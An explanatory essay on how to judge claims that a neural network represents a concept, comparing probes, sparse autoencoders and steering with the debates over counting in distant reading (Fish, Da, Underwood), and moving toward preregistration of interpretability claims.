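# How to tell discovery from projection in claims about what neural networks represent

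## What it means to say that a network represents a concept

A neural network is a computer program built from many simple arithmetic units. Its settings come from training on data, not from a programmer. So the engineers who train a language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text) can read every number inside it without knowing what any of them are for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Many of its results have the form "this network represents X", where X may be sentiment, coffee or deception.

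People want to know which of a network's numbers represent a concept such as deception so that they can monitor those numbers while the model runs, or change them. But a network holds so many numbers that someone searching for a concept has a good chance of finding something that looks like it, whether or not the network represents it. Literary scholars faced the same problem when they began using computers to analyze large numbers of novels. They had to ask whether a pattern belonged to what they were studying or came from the researcher, the data or the method.

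### Activations and directions

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a network reads old letters, and for the sentence "It rained all night" one layer computes the activation (3, 4). That is a point on graph paper, three steps right and four steps up. A direction is a fixed arrow on the same paper. Researchers take it to stand for a concept when activations lie further along it the more of the concept there is in the input. Say the arrow for rain is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The component of the activation along that direction is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. A sentence about a wedding might have the activation (4, −3), which lies just as far from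 the origin, and its component along the rain direction is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. (Mathematicians call this operation projection. Interpretability also needs that word for a kind of mistake, so "component" is the safer name.)

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version in which an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions, and each weight measures how strongly one property is present. Two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. A network that stores more concepts than its activations have numbers must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap can make one concept look like another. Suppose the direction for trains is (1, 0) and the direction for rain is (0.6,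 0.8). A letter about a train, with no rain in it, might have the activation (5, 0). Its component along the rain direction is 3, all of which comes from the train.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

The older way to find a direction starts from the concept. A researcher collects, say, 500 sentences that mention rain and 500 that don't, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activation. The usual linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, and training adjusts the weights until the weighted sum is high for the rain sentences and low for the others. Testing the probe on new sentences shows whether it has learned more than the particular examples. Since the list of weights is as long as the activation, it also gives a direction.

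*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits of probing. A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already thought of and defined well enough to label. And a successful probe shows that activations correlate with the concept, but not whether the network uses that information.

A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end, with no concept in mind. It is a second, smaller network, which researchers train to rebuild activations out of a large learned dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the decomposition in a form that comes to this:

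x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each z is how strongly that direction enters the sum. Most of the z's are zero for any given input. To compute a z, the autoencoder typically takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. Researchers call each item in the dictionary a latent. Many papers call it a "feature", but as Sharkey and colleagues note, that word also has several other meanings.

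Training pushes down both the squared error of the rebuilt activation and a penalty on the total of the strengths. A dictionary that contains the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), rebuilds the earlier activation (3, 4) exactly with strengths 3 and 4, for a total of 7. A dictionary that contains (0.6, 0.8) does so with a single strength of 5, so its penalty is lower. If many activations lie along that line, training will tend to put a latent there. The calculation doesn't involve rain or any other concept, and the method assumes that the latents match the network's own units.

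The dictionaries are large. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 numbers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, used up to about 34 million, with fewer than 300 active on average on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, so someone still has to label the latents. Researchers usually find the texts on which a latent is most active and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, show examples from the top twenty. Because there can be millions of latents, too many for people to label by hand, researchers use a language model to summarize each latent's texts in a short label. They can then score the label by how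 well a language model given only the label predicts where the latent is active. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) stress in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such a label is based entirely on what activates the latent, so it gives no information about how the latent affects the network's output.

Steering supplies information of that second kind. A researcher strengthens or weakens a direction or a latent while the network runs and observes how the output changes. Adding twice the rain direction to (3, 4) gives (4.2, 5.6), which raises the component along rain from 5 to 7. If the network then writes about umbrellas, the direction has some influence on talk of rain. Because the rain and train directions overlap, the same addition also raises the component along train from 3 to 4.2.

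### Four claims of different strength

"The network represents rain" can mean at least four things. From weakest to strongest:

1. Somebody can predict from the activations whether a letter mentions rain.
2. One unit (a neuron, a latent or a direction) tracks rain specifically.
3. The network uses that unit when it produces text about rain.
4. The unit matches what people mean by rain, across contexts.

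Being able to predict a concept from a network's activity is not enough to show that the network represents it. In *Use and usability*, a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation", Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that if carrying information were enough, a person's heart rate would represent excitement. How well a concept can be predicted also depends on the predictor. Shi and colleagues describe a network that keeps rain and trains in a single number: 1 for rain, −1 for a train, and 0 for neither or both. If each topic appears independently in one letter out of a hundred, the rule "a positive number means rain" accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance in rain. The best linear readout accounts for half of it, however rare the topics are. They conclude that a low score from a linear probe does not show that a concept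 is absent.

Templeton and colleagues define specificity as the concept being reliably present whenever the latent is active, so a latent specific to rain should rarely activate on text about anything else. A reader is likely to assume the converse too, that the latent is active whenever the concept is present. Suppose a latent is active on 100 letters, and 95 of them mention rain. It is specific, but if 1,000 letters in the collection mention rain, it has missed 905 of them, and calling it "the rain latent" overstates how much it detects.

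A system can contain information that is easy to read out but that nothing uses. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A person navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets, so on Yetman's account the map represents only the streets. To find out which information a network uses, researchers generally have to intervene, by steering or by removing the unit.

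The claim about human concepts faces Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, an old puzzle from the philosophy of mind. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the example of a state that dogs normally trigger and that a horse triggers in poor light. When the horse triggers it, the state could be a mistaken "dog" or a correct "dog, or horse in poor light", and a record of what activates the state fits both answers. Philosophers have mostly replied by asking what the state is for: what evolution or learning shaped it to do, and how the rest of the system uses it. The rain latent raises the same question if it is also active on burst pipes and on tears that "rained down". It might be a rain unit that is wrong in those cases or a falling-water unit that is right in all of them. A researcher who labels it "rain" assumes the first answer, perhaps without noticing.

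The claims are ordered from weak to strong by evidence, and a stronger claim does not always imply every weaker one. For example, a network could constantly use the concept of rain while spreading it over so many neurons and latents that no single unit tracks it. Shi and colleagues make the same point about their own finer scale, which has six levels.

Ronge and colleagues quote a working definition from Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). Under this definition, a part of a model represents a learned concept if the part activates when instances of the concept appear in the input, and if manipulating the part changes the concept's functional role in the model's prediction. In Freiesleben's example, some part of a network is active each time the network adds, and removing that part leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before.

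The definition is useful because it links what activates a unit to what the unit does, and a claim can fail an experimental test of either. Read literally, it is still too easy to satisfy. A unit that is active on every text coactivates with rain, and removing it may well spoil the network's sentences about rain along with all its other sentences. A requirement of specificity therefore has to be added. The definition also sets no condition on contexts. Yetman is more demanding here, requiring that the information in a state enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances, including circumstances that never actually arise.

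### Discovery and projection

A finding is a discovery if the analysis would have given a different result on a network that lacked the claimed property. For example, an analyst who reports a direction that represents rain has discovered one if the same analysis would have found none in a network that doesn't represent rain. Projection is reading into a network a concept that came from the analyst, the method or the data. Sharkey and colleagues use "project" in this sense when they warn that interpreters may project human understanding onto models with unfamiliar concepts.

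A claim that comes from projection can still be true. The network may really have a rain direction, but the analyst would have reported one even if it didn't, so the report is no evidence that the direction exists.

The choice of examples can introduce projection. Suppose an analyst takes the rain letters from a box of letters a farmer wrote in November, and the dry ones from a box written in July. The probe separates them well, but it would do equally well on a network that represents the month and not rain. Freiesleben makes the general point that in methods of this type the examples define the concept, so the resulting direction may stand for anything else the examples share.

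Projection can also enter through the analyst's choices. The network that reads the letters has twelve layers, and the analyst tries five cut-offs for how large a component must be to count as "rain". That makes sixty versions of the result, and the one that looks much better than the rest goes into the paper. The analyst also chooses the label. Given a mixed pile of letters, an analyst who hopes for rain will write "rain" where somebody else might have written "gloom" or "farm work". Readers can seldom see these choices because, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, papers usually present only the final description and leave out the rounds of guessing and testing that led to it.

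Projection can also enter through a method that can return only one kind of answer. Suppose the network has no rain direction and instead arranges the twelve months in a ring. A linear probe cannot return a ring, so when fitted to the farmer's letters it returns a direction from July towards November, which the analyst labels "rain". Sparse autoencoders also rely on assumptions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) identifies the most basic one, that concepts are directions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each design adds more, with some common types assuming that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others, and another assuming that concepts differ by angle and all take up the same number of dimensions. Labelling has the same weakness unless the instructions allow the answer "these texts have nothing in common".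 Even a network that has learned nothing would give the analyst a direction with twenty top letters to label.

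## The quarrel over distant reading

Distant reading is the study of literature by looking for patterns across many texts, now usually with a computer. To learn how detective fiction changed over a century, a scholar might have a program count the words in each of a thousand detective stories, then compare the counts by decade. The critic Franco Moretti coined the phrase around 2000. Cultural analytics and computational literary studies are other names for much the same work.

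Distant reading is older than its name, and it comes more from social science than from computing. In *Reading the Romance* (1984), Janice Radway studied what romance novels do for the women who read them. She gave questionnaires to a group of women who used the same bookstore, interviewed them, and worked systematically through a sample of twenty novels. Critics had usually read a romance themselves and inferred its effect on other people. Radway found that the women used the books partly to declare independence from their duties as wives and mothers, even when the heroines had traditional roles. In "The Slaughterhouse of Literature" (2000), Moretti read about twenty detective stories and noted what part clues played in each. Both methods can be used without a computer, and in both the scholar chooses a question and a sample before reaching a conclusion.

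That order matters because somebody with 100,000 novels to quote from can find three that support almost any generalization, so three supporting novels are hardly evidence. An interpretability researcher with 34 million latents to choose from has the same problem.

### Fish on what a count means

The literary theorist Stanley Fish made the best-known objection to counting in a talk in the early 1970s. Ted Underwood, who practises distant reading at the University of Illinois, retells it in a 2017 blog post, *We're probably due for another discussion of Stanley Fish*. Louis Milic had studied Jonathan Swift's prose and shown that Swift habitually piles up words in series. Milic concluded that the habit "argues a fertile and well stocked mind". Fish asked why it wasn't evidence of an anal-retentive personality instead.

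Fish disputed what Milic inferred from the count, not the count itself. Ten more essays by Swift would make the count more certain but wouldn't help decide between the two personalities. Milic needed a different kind of evidence, such as a finding that writers already known to be widely read use more series than other writers do.

Fish's *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One* takes the objection further with a story from the summer of 1971. The reading assignment from a morning linguistics class was still on the blackboard. It was a column of surnames, all but the last belonging to linguists: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes, Ohman. A question mark followed the last name because Fish couldn't remember how to spell it. Fish drew a frame around the list, wrote "p. 43" above it, and told the next class, who were studying seventeenth-century religious poetry, that it was a religious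 poem. The students immediately began interpreting it. They took Jacobs as Jacob's ladder, Rosenbaum (German for "rose tree") as the Virgin Mary, and Thorne as the crown of thorns. They read the question mark as a deliberate ambiguity. One student counted letters and found that the most prominent were S, O and N, which spell "son".

Fish repeated the exercise at nine or ten universities, with the same result even when the participants knew that the list had started as an assignment. He concluded that readers make poems rather than find them, using rules they share with a community. By his own account, the students could have turned any list of names, or even a blank blackboard, into a religious poem, so their finding one is no evidence that one was there. This narrower conclusion is enough for judging evidence. In the terms used here, their reading was projection, and Fish had shown it by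 running the procedure on a text he knew was not a poem.

The demonstration has gaps, though. Fish told the students that the list was a poem, so it doesn't show whether they could have told a poem from a list of names themselves. A fairer test would have mixed the two, unlabeled. The list also constrained the students' reading somewhat, since Fish admits that they could do least with Hayes. And the letter count, which anyone could have checked, is wrong. S occurs three times in the six names, while A and E each occur four times, as often as O and N.

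Fish returned to the subject in a January 2012 *New York Times* column, where he complained that digital scholars work backwards: "first you run the numbers" and then you see whether they suggest an interpretation (quoted in Anderson 2012, *Stanley Fish is at it again*). His example of the proper order came from *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 pamphlet against censorship. Milton writes that bishops and presbyters "are the same to us both name and thing". Fish heard this argument in the sounds as well. Both names contain b and p, which are nearly the same consonant, and the sentences that follow contain what Fish called an "orgy" of b's and p's.

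In *The "dance of the p's and b's"*, on Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman counted 2,938 p's and b's among the pamphlet's 50,433 consonant letters, or 5.8 per cent. The three paragraphs that Fish had in mind have 125 out of 1,836, or 6.8 per cent. At the pamphlet's average rate they would have 107, so the excess is 18 letters. If p's and b's fell at random, a stretch of that length would have 18 or more extra about one time in twenty-five. But the pamphlet has room for 27 such stretches, and the chance that at least one of them would have that many is about two in three. Liberman found nine or ten other peaks, some of them higher. They come where the subject calls for words like "parish" and "prelate", or "press" and "printer".

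One reader of the post objected, reasonably, that a passage needn't be unusual for its sounds to matter if Milton has just drawn attention to them. Other readers had a simpler explanation of the sentence. The early churches used "bishop" and "presbyter" for the same people, and Milton had already written in another pamphlet that the two were one in name and office. That pamphlet seems to be stronger evidence than Liberman's percentages, because it bears directly on what Milton meant. Fish did have his interpretation before he found the pattern, as he recommends. But he never said how few b's and p's would have counted against it, so having the interpretation first did little to protect him from projection.

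Distant readers conceded part of the argument. Witmore (2012), in *What did Stanley Fish count, and when did he start counting it?*, agreed that nothing in a text becomes evidence until an interpretation makes it count. Underwood (2012), in *Discovery and hypothesis testing*, replied that Fish was treating critics as if they had no process of discovery. Critics search too but don't report it, and a full-text search engine will find three examples of just about anything.

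Underwood's longer answer builds on a later essay by Fish, from 1976, which he reads as saying that a community of readers anchors an interpretation. A distant reader can therefore start from a community's judgements, such as which novels a group of reviewers noticed, and train a model to predict which other books resemble those novels. Underwood grants that this is circular, but it can still produce surprises, because a model built on one group's choices may or may not match a model built on another's. He is more wary of methods that find patterns unaided and leave somebody to name them afterwards. A probe resembles the models he prefers, and a sparse autoencoder resembles the methods he is more wary of.

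### Da's re-runs and the replies

Nan Z. Da, who taught literature at the University of Notre Dame, challenged the field's numerical results in *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies* (2019). Da criticized fourteen studies and argued that, across the field, "what is robust is obvious", meaning that any reader could have supplied the results that survive reasonable changes to the method or the sample. The surprising results, Da argued, disappear when somebody changes a list of words or drops a few texts. Even a critic of the article, in Digital Humanities Now's *Let's fight some more about the digital humanities!*, admired Da for tracking down data sets and reconstructing analyses.

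*Critical Inquiry*, which published the article, gave Da's targets and others space to answer in an online forum, *Computational Literary Studies* (2019). Two of the targets, Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So, had built a model of stream of consciousness, the style in which a novel follows a character's thoughts. The model used thirteen measurements of style, and they reported that ten of these together reliably separated stream-of-consciousness passages from realist ones. The most distinctive measurement was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a passage divided by the total number of words. When Da recomputed the ratio after removing a standard list of stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "and"), the strong association with stream of consciousness disappeared.

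Two invented passages show how that can happen. "The rain and the wind and the rain" has eight words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.5. "Rain fell, wind rose, rain fell, wind dropped" also has eight words, but five different ones, so its ratio is about 0.63. Removing "the" and "and" reduces the first passage to "rain wind rain" and raises its ratio to 0.67, while the second stays at 0.63. The first passage now has the higher ratio, although both calculations are correct.

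Long and So replied that the ratios with and without stopwords are two separate measurements. Their model had included both, and the one without stopwords had contributed very little. They had also chosen their own stopword list to suit fiction of the period. Their main objection was that Da had tested one measurement without re-running the model, which they compared to pressing one piano key and declaring the whole instrument out of tune. Da answered that this measurement had accounted for most of the model's result.

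Measuring how accurately the model sorts passages with Da's version of the ratio would settle much of this dispute. Suppose the full model sorts 95 passages in 100 correctly. If it still sorts 93 correctly with Da's version, it hardly depends on what she found. If it sorts only 60 correctly, she was right that the ratio is key. Neither side gave this figure in the forum, where Da said that she needed more time to run the alternatives. The figure would also show only whether the model works. A scholar who claims that stream of consciousness has a more varied vocabulary is relying on the ratio alone, so Da's test bears on that claim whatever the model's accuracy.

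Long and So had also trained a classifier to tell English-language haiku from other poems. Da tested it on English translations of Chinese couplets, and Japanese poems from long before the haiku existed, and it misclassified non-haiku as haiku. Long and So called the choice of couplets misguided and said it smacked of Orientalism, since it grouped Chinese and English poems together for seeming "Asian". They had devoted more than twelve pages of their article to the history of the English haiku. Da answered that the classifier would accept any equally short text that shared its keywords, and that Long and So, not she, had chosen to use keywords as evidence.

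Which side is right depends on what the classifier was supposed to show. If the claim is that it separates the haiku in a collection from the other poems in that collection, it does so regardless of how it sorts a Chinese couplet. But if the claim is that it has learned what makes a poem a haiku, it should be tested on short poems with similar imagery, and it failed that test. The choice of comparison poems defined "not a haiku" for the classifier, just as the farmer's July letters defined "no rain" for the probe, and Da's test shows how much the result depended on that choice.

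Topic models were Da's clearest example of fragility. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a collection into groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and a scholar then reads each group and names it. Da's article showed that the method can produce different topics each time it runs. Underwood replied in the Critical Inquiry forum that all the scholars she cited acknowledge this, and that humanists mostly use topic models to explore. Da answered that the topics also changed when she removed one document out of a hundred. Calling the work exploratory is a good defence for a scholar who uses a topic to decide what to read next, but not for one who publishes a claim about the topic itself.

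Mark Algee-Hewitt, who directs Stanford's Literary Lab, went further in defence of exploration. Da had criticized a study in which he and Andrew Piper arranged a large collection of texts by their closeness to the language of Goethe's *Werther*. Algee-Hewitt wrote of the arrangement that "it does not prove or disprove, it is not right or wrong". This protects the arrangement from Da's criticism, but a result that cannot be wrong cannot be a discovery, because a discovery has to be something that could have come out differently. The readings that the arrangement prompts can be wrong, and they need evidence of their own.

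Da was wrong about one case. She said that Underwood's study of genres should have compared detective stories with other fiction from the same years, but withdrew the criticism when Underwood pointed out that he had done this. She kept another criticism, which is harder to answer. The study found detective fiction more stable over time than several other genres, but in Da's view it effectively defined a stable genre as one that steadily used some 10,000 common words. She argued that Underwood therefore could not refute Moretti's conjecture that genres come and go with the generations, because he was testing different definitions of genre and change. A genre might keep its vocabulary while its plots changed completely.

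Other replies concerned the article as a whole. Piper, of McGill University, compared it with the Open Science Collaboration's attempt to repeat psychology studies, which drew a hundred studies from a single year of three journals. Da gave no rule for choosing the fourteen articles she examined, applied different criteria to each, and found fault with all of them. *Response by the Special Interest Group on Digital Literary Stylistics* (2019), a statement by Herrmann, Bories and colleagues, adds that Da ignored work from outside North America and whole families of methods for studying words in context. Katherine Bode, a literary scholar at the Australian National University, observed in the forum that Da defined the field as research on word counts and then faulted it for relying on word counts. These replies show that fourteen hand-picked articles cannot support a verdict on a field, but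 they don't address whether a particular ratio or topic is fragile.

Piper also caught a statistical error by Da, who had written that statistics assumes there is no difference 95 per cent of the time. The usual 5 per cent threshold means that when there is no difference, a test will wrongly report one 5 per cent of the time, and Da corrected her wording accordingly. But Piper misread the threshold too, taking it to mean that researchers who conclude there is a difference will be mistaken 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that scholars test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and that the tests detect 80 of those. Of the 900 false hypotheses, 45 will also pass, so 36 per cent of the 125 positive findings will be mistaken. If only 10 of the 1,000 are true, the proportion rises to about 86 per cent. Researchers who search a large dictionary of latents for a rare concept should expect an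 error rate closer to the second figure.

### Obvious results and poor proxies

Da's dilemma fails if even one result is both robust and surprising, and some seem to be. Bode's *A World of Fiction* (2018) studied around 10,000 novels and novellas from nineteenth-century Australian newspapers. Scholars had generally held that these stories left out Aboriginal people, in keeping with the legal fiction that the land had belonged to nobody. Bode found Aboriginal characters in many of them. Anyone can check this finding by reading the stories, so it doesn't depend on a delicate statistic.

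*Unjust Readings* (Barrett, 2025) describes an older example. The critic Northrop Frye had argued that Canadian writers imagine themselves in a garrison against a harsh and indifferent world. In the late 1960s a graduate student, Sandra Djwa, put the work of fourteen Canadian poets onto roughly 300,000 punched cards, had a computer count the words, and sorted them into themes. She concluded that the idea of an isolated, cold north does not appear in the earliest poets. Fish's objection applies to the themes, which Djwa drew up by hand from a critic's understanding of the poems. But her choice of themes didn't determine how often the earliest poets used the words in them, so the count could have supported Frye. Because it didn't, it is evidence against him. Barrett doesn't report whether the finding would survive a different sorting of the words.

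Da's reply in the Critical Inquiry forum ruled out such examples as evidence. If a computational finding agrees with existing knowledge or contradicts it, she wrote, that is no sign that the finding is correct. It is "tautological at best, merely superficial at worst". Bode objected that this allows only one answer to whether the methods are useful. In an afterword to the forum, which Barrett quotes, Fish wrote that he did not care what form the analyses took, since "I know in advance that they will fail". This version of the charge can be set aside, because a verdict that no result could change doesn't help us judge any particular result.

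Da (2020), in *Critical Response III. On EDA, Complexity, and Redundancy*, concedes that "you already knew that" is too blunt a complaint. Some of the best criticism puts into words what readers had half felt. For example, the thriller section of David Mitchell's novel *Cloud Atlas* is the only part in the present tense. A reader may finish the book without being able to say so, yet find it obvious once someone points it out. The complaint is stronger when everyone could have stated the result beforehand. Asking people to predict the result before showing it to them would distinguish the two cases, but neither side seems to have done this.

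The rejoinder puts more weight on proxies. Da argues that computational critics measure something easy to count and then write as though they had measured metaphor, character or complexity. A cluster of words can pass for a theme because it looks like the clusters that critics have always traced. Underwood (2020), in *Critical Response II. The Theoretical Divide Driving Debates about Computation*, notes that only one of the forum's eight scholars accepted Da's quantitative argument. But agreement among scholars, several of whom were defending their own work, is a weak answer to her, and the complaint about proxies doesn't depend on her arithmetic. That complaint has held up best of all her charges. Her charge of fragility also stands wherever a scholar makes a claim about one particular topic or measurement.

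Fish's charge that the reader supplies the meaning also stands, but it applies to every kind of reading. Da had advised critics to "just read the texts", and Fish endorsed the advice in his afterword. Barrett points out that Fish had argued in 1982 that no one can simply go back to the text, because that text already depends on an interpretation. Humanists who work with computers have often said the same about their own tools. Johanna Drucker proposed calling data "capta", from the Latin for "taken", because somebody always chooses what to record. Alan Liu wrote that it is not clear how people can get from "a signal discovered by a machine" to a concept they understand, a description that fits sparse autoencoders almost exactly.

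Other evidence can sometimes support such an inference. Lauren Klein made a topic model of American abolitionist newspapers and found that the ones edited by Mary Ann Shadd and Lydia Maria Child gave far more space to family and everyday life than Frederick Douglass's paper did. Klein took this as a trace of editorial work that historians had overlooked. Inferring labour from topics alone would be as loose as Milic's inference from series to a well-stocked mind. But Klein also had a letter in which Child complained of the "flood" of work that editing brought.

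### The same charges against claims about networks

Critics could bring four charges from the quarrel against a claim about a network. The right-hand column uses the network that reads old letters as an example.

| Charge | In distant reading | In a claim about a network |
|---|---|---|
| The result is obvious | A program confirms what every reader of a genre could have said beforehand | A probe for rain does no better than a search for the word "rain" |
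| The result is fragile | Topics change when Da removes one document in a hundred | The rain latent is missing when researchers train a second autoencoder from a different random start |
| The statistic does not measure the claim | A steady vocabulary stands in for a stable genre | Accurate prediction of rain from the activations stands in for the network's use of rain |
| The reader supplied the meaning | Fish's students find a religious poem in a list of surnames | An analyst reads the twenty top letters and writes "rain" where "gloom" would fit as well |

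A claim can avoid some of these problems and still have others. The probe the analyst trained on the farmer's letters might beat a keyword search and give nearly the same direction every time somebody retrains it on those letters, yet still detect November rather than what the analyst meant it to detect.

The comparison has limits because researchers can run experiments on a network that literary scholars can't run on a text. Nobody can have Milton write *Areopagitica* again on another subject to see whether the pattern of b's and p's recurs. A researcher can retrain a network from a different starting point, scramble its numbers and repeat the analysis, or remove a direction and see what the network writes. Claims about networks should meet a higher standard than claims about novels, since researchers can often test how a pattern would look if the claim were false, while literary scholars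 could only argue about it.

Literary scholars are better off in another respect, because a novel has readers who owe nothing to the scholar's theory, including its first reviewers, later critics, and ordinary people who bought it. These readers may disagree, but a scholar can at least find out what they thought. *Interpreting the Variorum* (Fish, 1976) describes commentators on Milton, as much as 270 years apart, taking opposite sides on the same disputed passages. People can also judge whether a letter mentions rain, so a probe can be checked against their judgments. But nobody has ever read an activation, so no archive holds an equivalent of Child's letter. Five people could agree on a label for the same latent, but if they all worked from the same twenty letters, their agreement may be evidence only about the letters.

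One objection doesn't carry over to neural networks at all. Bode (2023) argues that critics and defenders of computational literary studies both assume that computation and literature are separate things. For the critics, that makes the field a contradiction in terms. A neural network is itself computation, so no one can object that numbers leave out its essence. The risk comes later, when an analyst replaces the numbers with a word.

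The table is an argument by analogy, and the analogy may be a poor one. If it is right, each of the four charges should identify some bad published claims about networks that the other three miss. The analogy would be wrong, or at least unnecessary, if a single test, such as removing the direction and checking how the output changes, identified every bad claim.

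## Writing down the claim and the analysis before seeing the result

Stanley Fish never said how few b's and p's would have counted against his reading of Milton. A researcher who reports that a language model represents sentiment (whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) can also fail to say what result would count against the claim. Suppose a probe sorts 70 per cent of film reviews correctly. That is better than guessing, which gets 50 per cent, but it is a poor result if counting words like "awful" gets 80 per cent. A researcher who picks the comparison after seeing the probe's score can pick one that the probe beats.

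### Three choices inside a claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation of a network as a simpler model that stands in for it. The claim being made then depends on three choices: which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure the explanation's errors.

For sentiment, the question could be whether a given review is favourable, or how removing a certain direction would change the network's next sentence. An explanation may do well on one question and badly on the other. How well it does also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a direction misclassifies 5 per cent of ordinary reviews but 45 per cent of those with a negated judgement, such as "not good". If one review in ten has a negated judgement, the overall error is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 9 per cent. If half of them do, the same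 direction in the same network has an error of 25 per cent.

The researcher might allow only a single direction at a layer named beforehand as an explanation, or the best direction at any layer, or any classifier at all. The more explanations the researcher allows, the more likely one of them is to fit by chance.

Some measures of error can make a direction that fails look accurate. If 90 per cent of the reviews are favourable, a direction that classifies every review as favourable is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Averaging the separate error rates for favourable and unfavourable reviews gives 50 per cent.

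Making all three choices turns "the model represents sentiment" into a narrower claim that a test could show to be false, such as "one direction at layer 8 sorts restaurant reviews, half of them unfavourable, with at most 15 per cent errors".

### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons* also separates four kinds of failure that people tend to lump together as fragility.

Estimation error comes from having too little data, from chance differences between training runs, or from running many tests without correcting for how many were run. A direction that sorts 24 out of 40 reviews correctly may do so by chance, since guessing does at least that well about 13 per cent of the time. Testing the direction on more reviews would show whether it does better than guessing.

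Poor fit means that even the best admissible explanation describes the network badly, and more reviews don't fix it. For example, if the network represents praise for food and praise for service along two separate directions, no single direction will work well on restaurant reviews.

Several incompatible explanations may also fit equally well. For example, one direction might follow the reviewer's opinion and another the star rating mentioned in the text. If the opinion and the rating agree in every review in the collection, we can't use that collection to tell the directions apart.

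Finally, a researcher may measure something other than what the claim is about. In the paper's example, a probe reads a concept accurately, and a researcher offers that accuracy as evidence that the network computes the concept.

According to the paper, ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and comparison with networks that lack the claimed property deals with much of the mismatch between measure and claim. The paper describes the existence of several equally good explanations as the deepest problem. Writing down the analysis in advance helps mainly with estimation error, because it fixes the number of tests. It also puts the claim beside the measure, which makes a mismatch easier to notice.

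### What undisclosed choices do to a result

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

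When there is nothing to find, a test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance that twenty independent tests produce no false positives is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. The analyst who tried twelve layers and five cut-offs on the farmer's letters ran sixty tests. If those tests were independent, the chance would be 95 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and the tests would often agree, but it would still be well above 5 per cent.

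Searching also makes the winning result look bigger than it is. Suppose an analyst tests twenty directions that have nothing to do with sentiment, each on a separate batch of 200 reviews. Each direction will sort about half its reviews correctly, give or take 3.5 percentage points. On average, the best of the twenty will sort about 57 per cent correctly, but only 50 per cent on new reviews.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Twenty tests at 0.25 per cent each have a 4.9 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The correction would remove the false positives in the salmon scan. According to *The Dead Salmons*, it should also remove the weak correlations with sentiment that the paper's own demonstration found in an untrained language model. Correction matters even more with a sparse autoencoder. If all 73,728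 latents in a dictionary are tested for a link with sentiment at the 5 per cent level, about 3,700 will pass by chance.

A reader can only apply the correction if the paper says how many tests were run. Even then, an analyst may run only one test but choose it after looking at the data, so there is no number to divide by. In brain imaging, different choices of analysis have often given different answers. *The Dead Salmons* cites a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues in which different research groups got different results from the same data and question.

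Researchers can also choose the hypothesis after seeing the result. An analyst might expect to find sentiment in the last layer, find it in layer 7, and then write an introduction explaining why sentiment should appear in the middle layers. Psychologists call this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after results are known". Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) point out in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* that people can do this without meaning to, through hindsight and the wish to confirm what they believe. The result is then more likely to be a false positive than the paper makes it seem. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles in biostatistics and argue that most published research on statistical methods is exploratory, even when it looks like a test of a hypothesis.

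Using an unsupervised method doesn't protect against projection. Researchers don't specify which concepts a sparse autoencoder should find, but they usually have some in mind. If those concepts don't turn up, they can change the dictionary size, the penalty or the training texts and train it again. Critics of the method regard this as indirect supervision, because the researchers are steering towards an outcome they already had in mind. The critics don't count how often this happens, and readers can't either unless papers list every autoencoder the researchers trained and discarded.

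### A plan for the sentiment claim

Preregistration is meant to remove these freedoms. Lange and colleagues describe it as the public, time-stamped registration of a study plan before anyone collects the data or gets access to them. Researchers usually deposit the plan with an independent registry such as the Open Science Framework. For a claim about a network, the steps are roughly these:

1. Explore freely on one set of data, and note what looks promising.
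2. Write the claim down with the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error all fixed.
3. Fix the rest of the analysis, including the amount of data and the rules for leaving any of it out.
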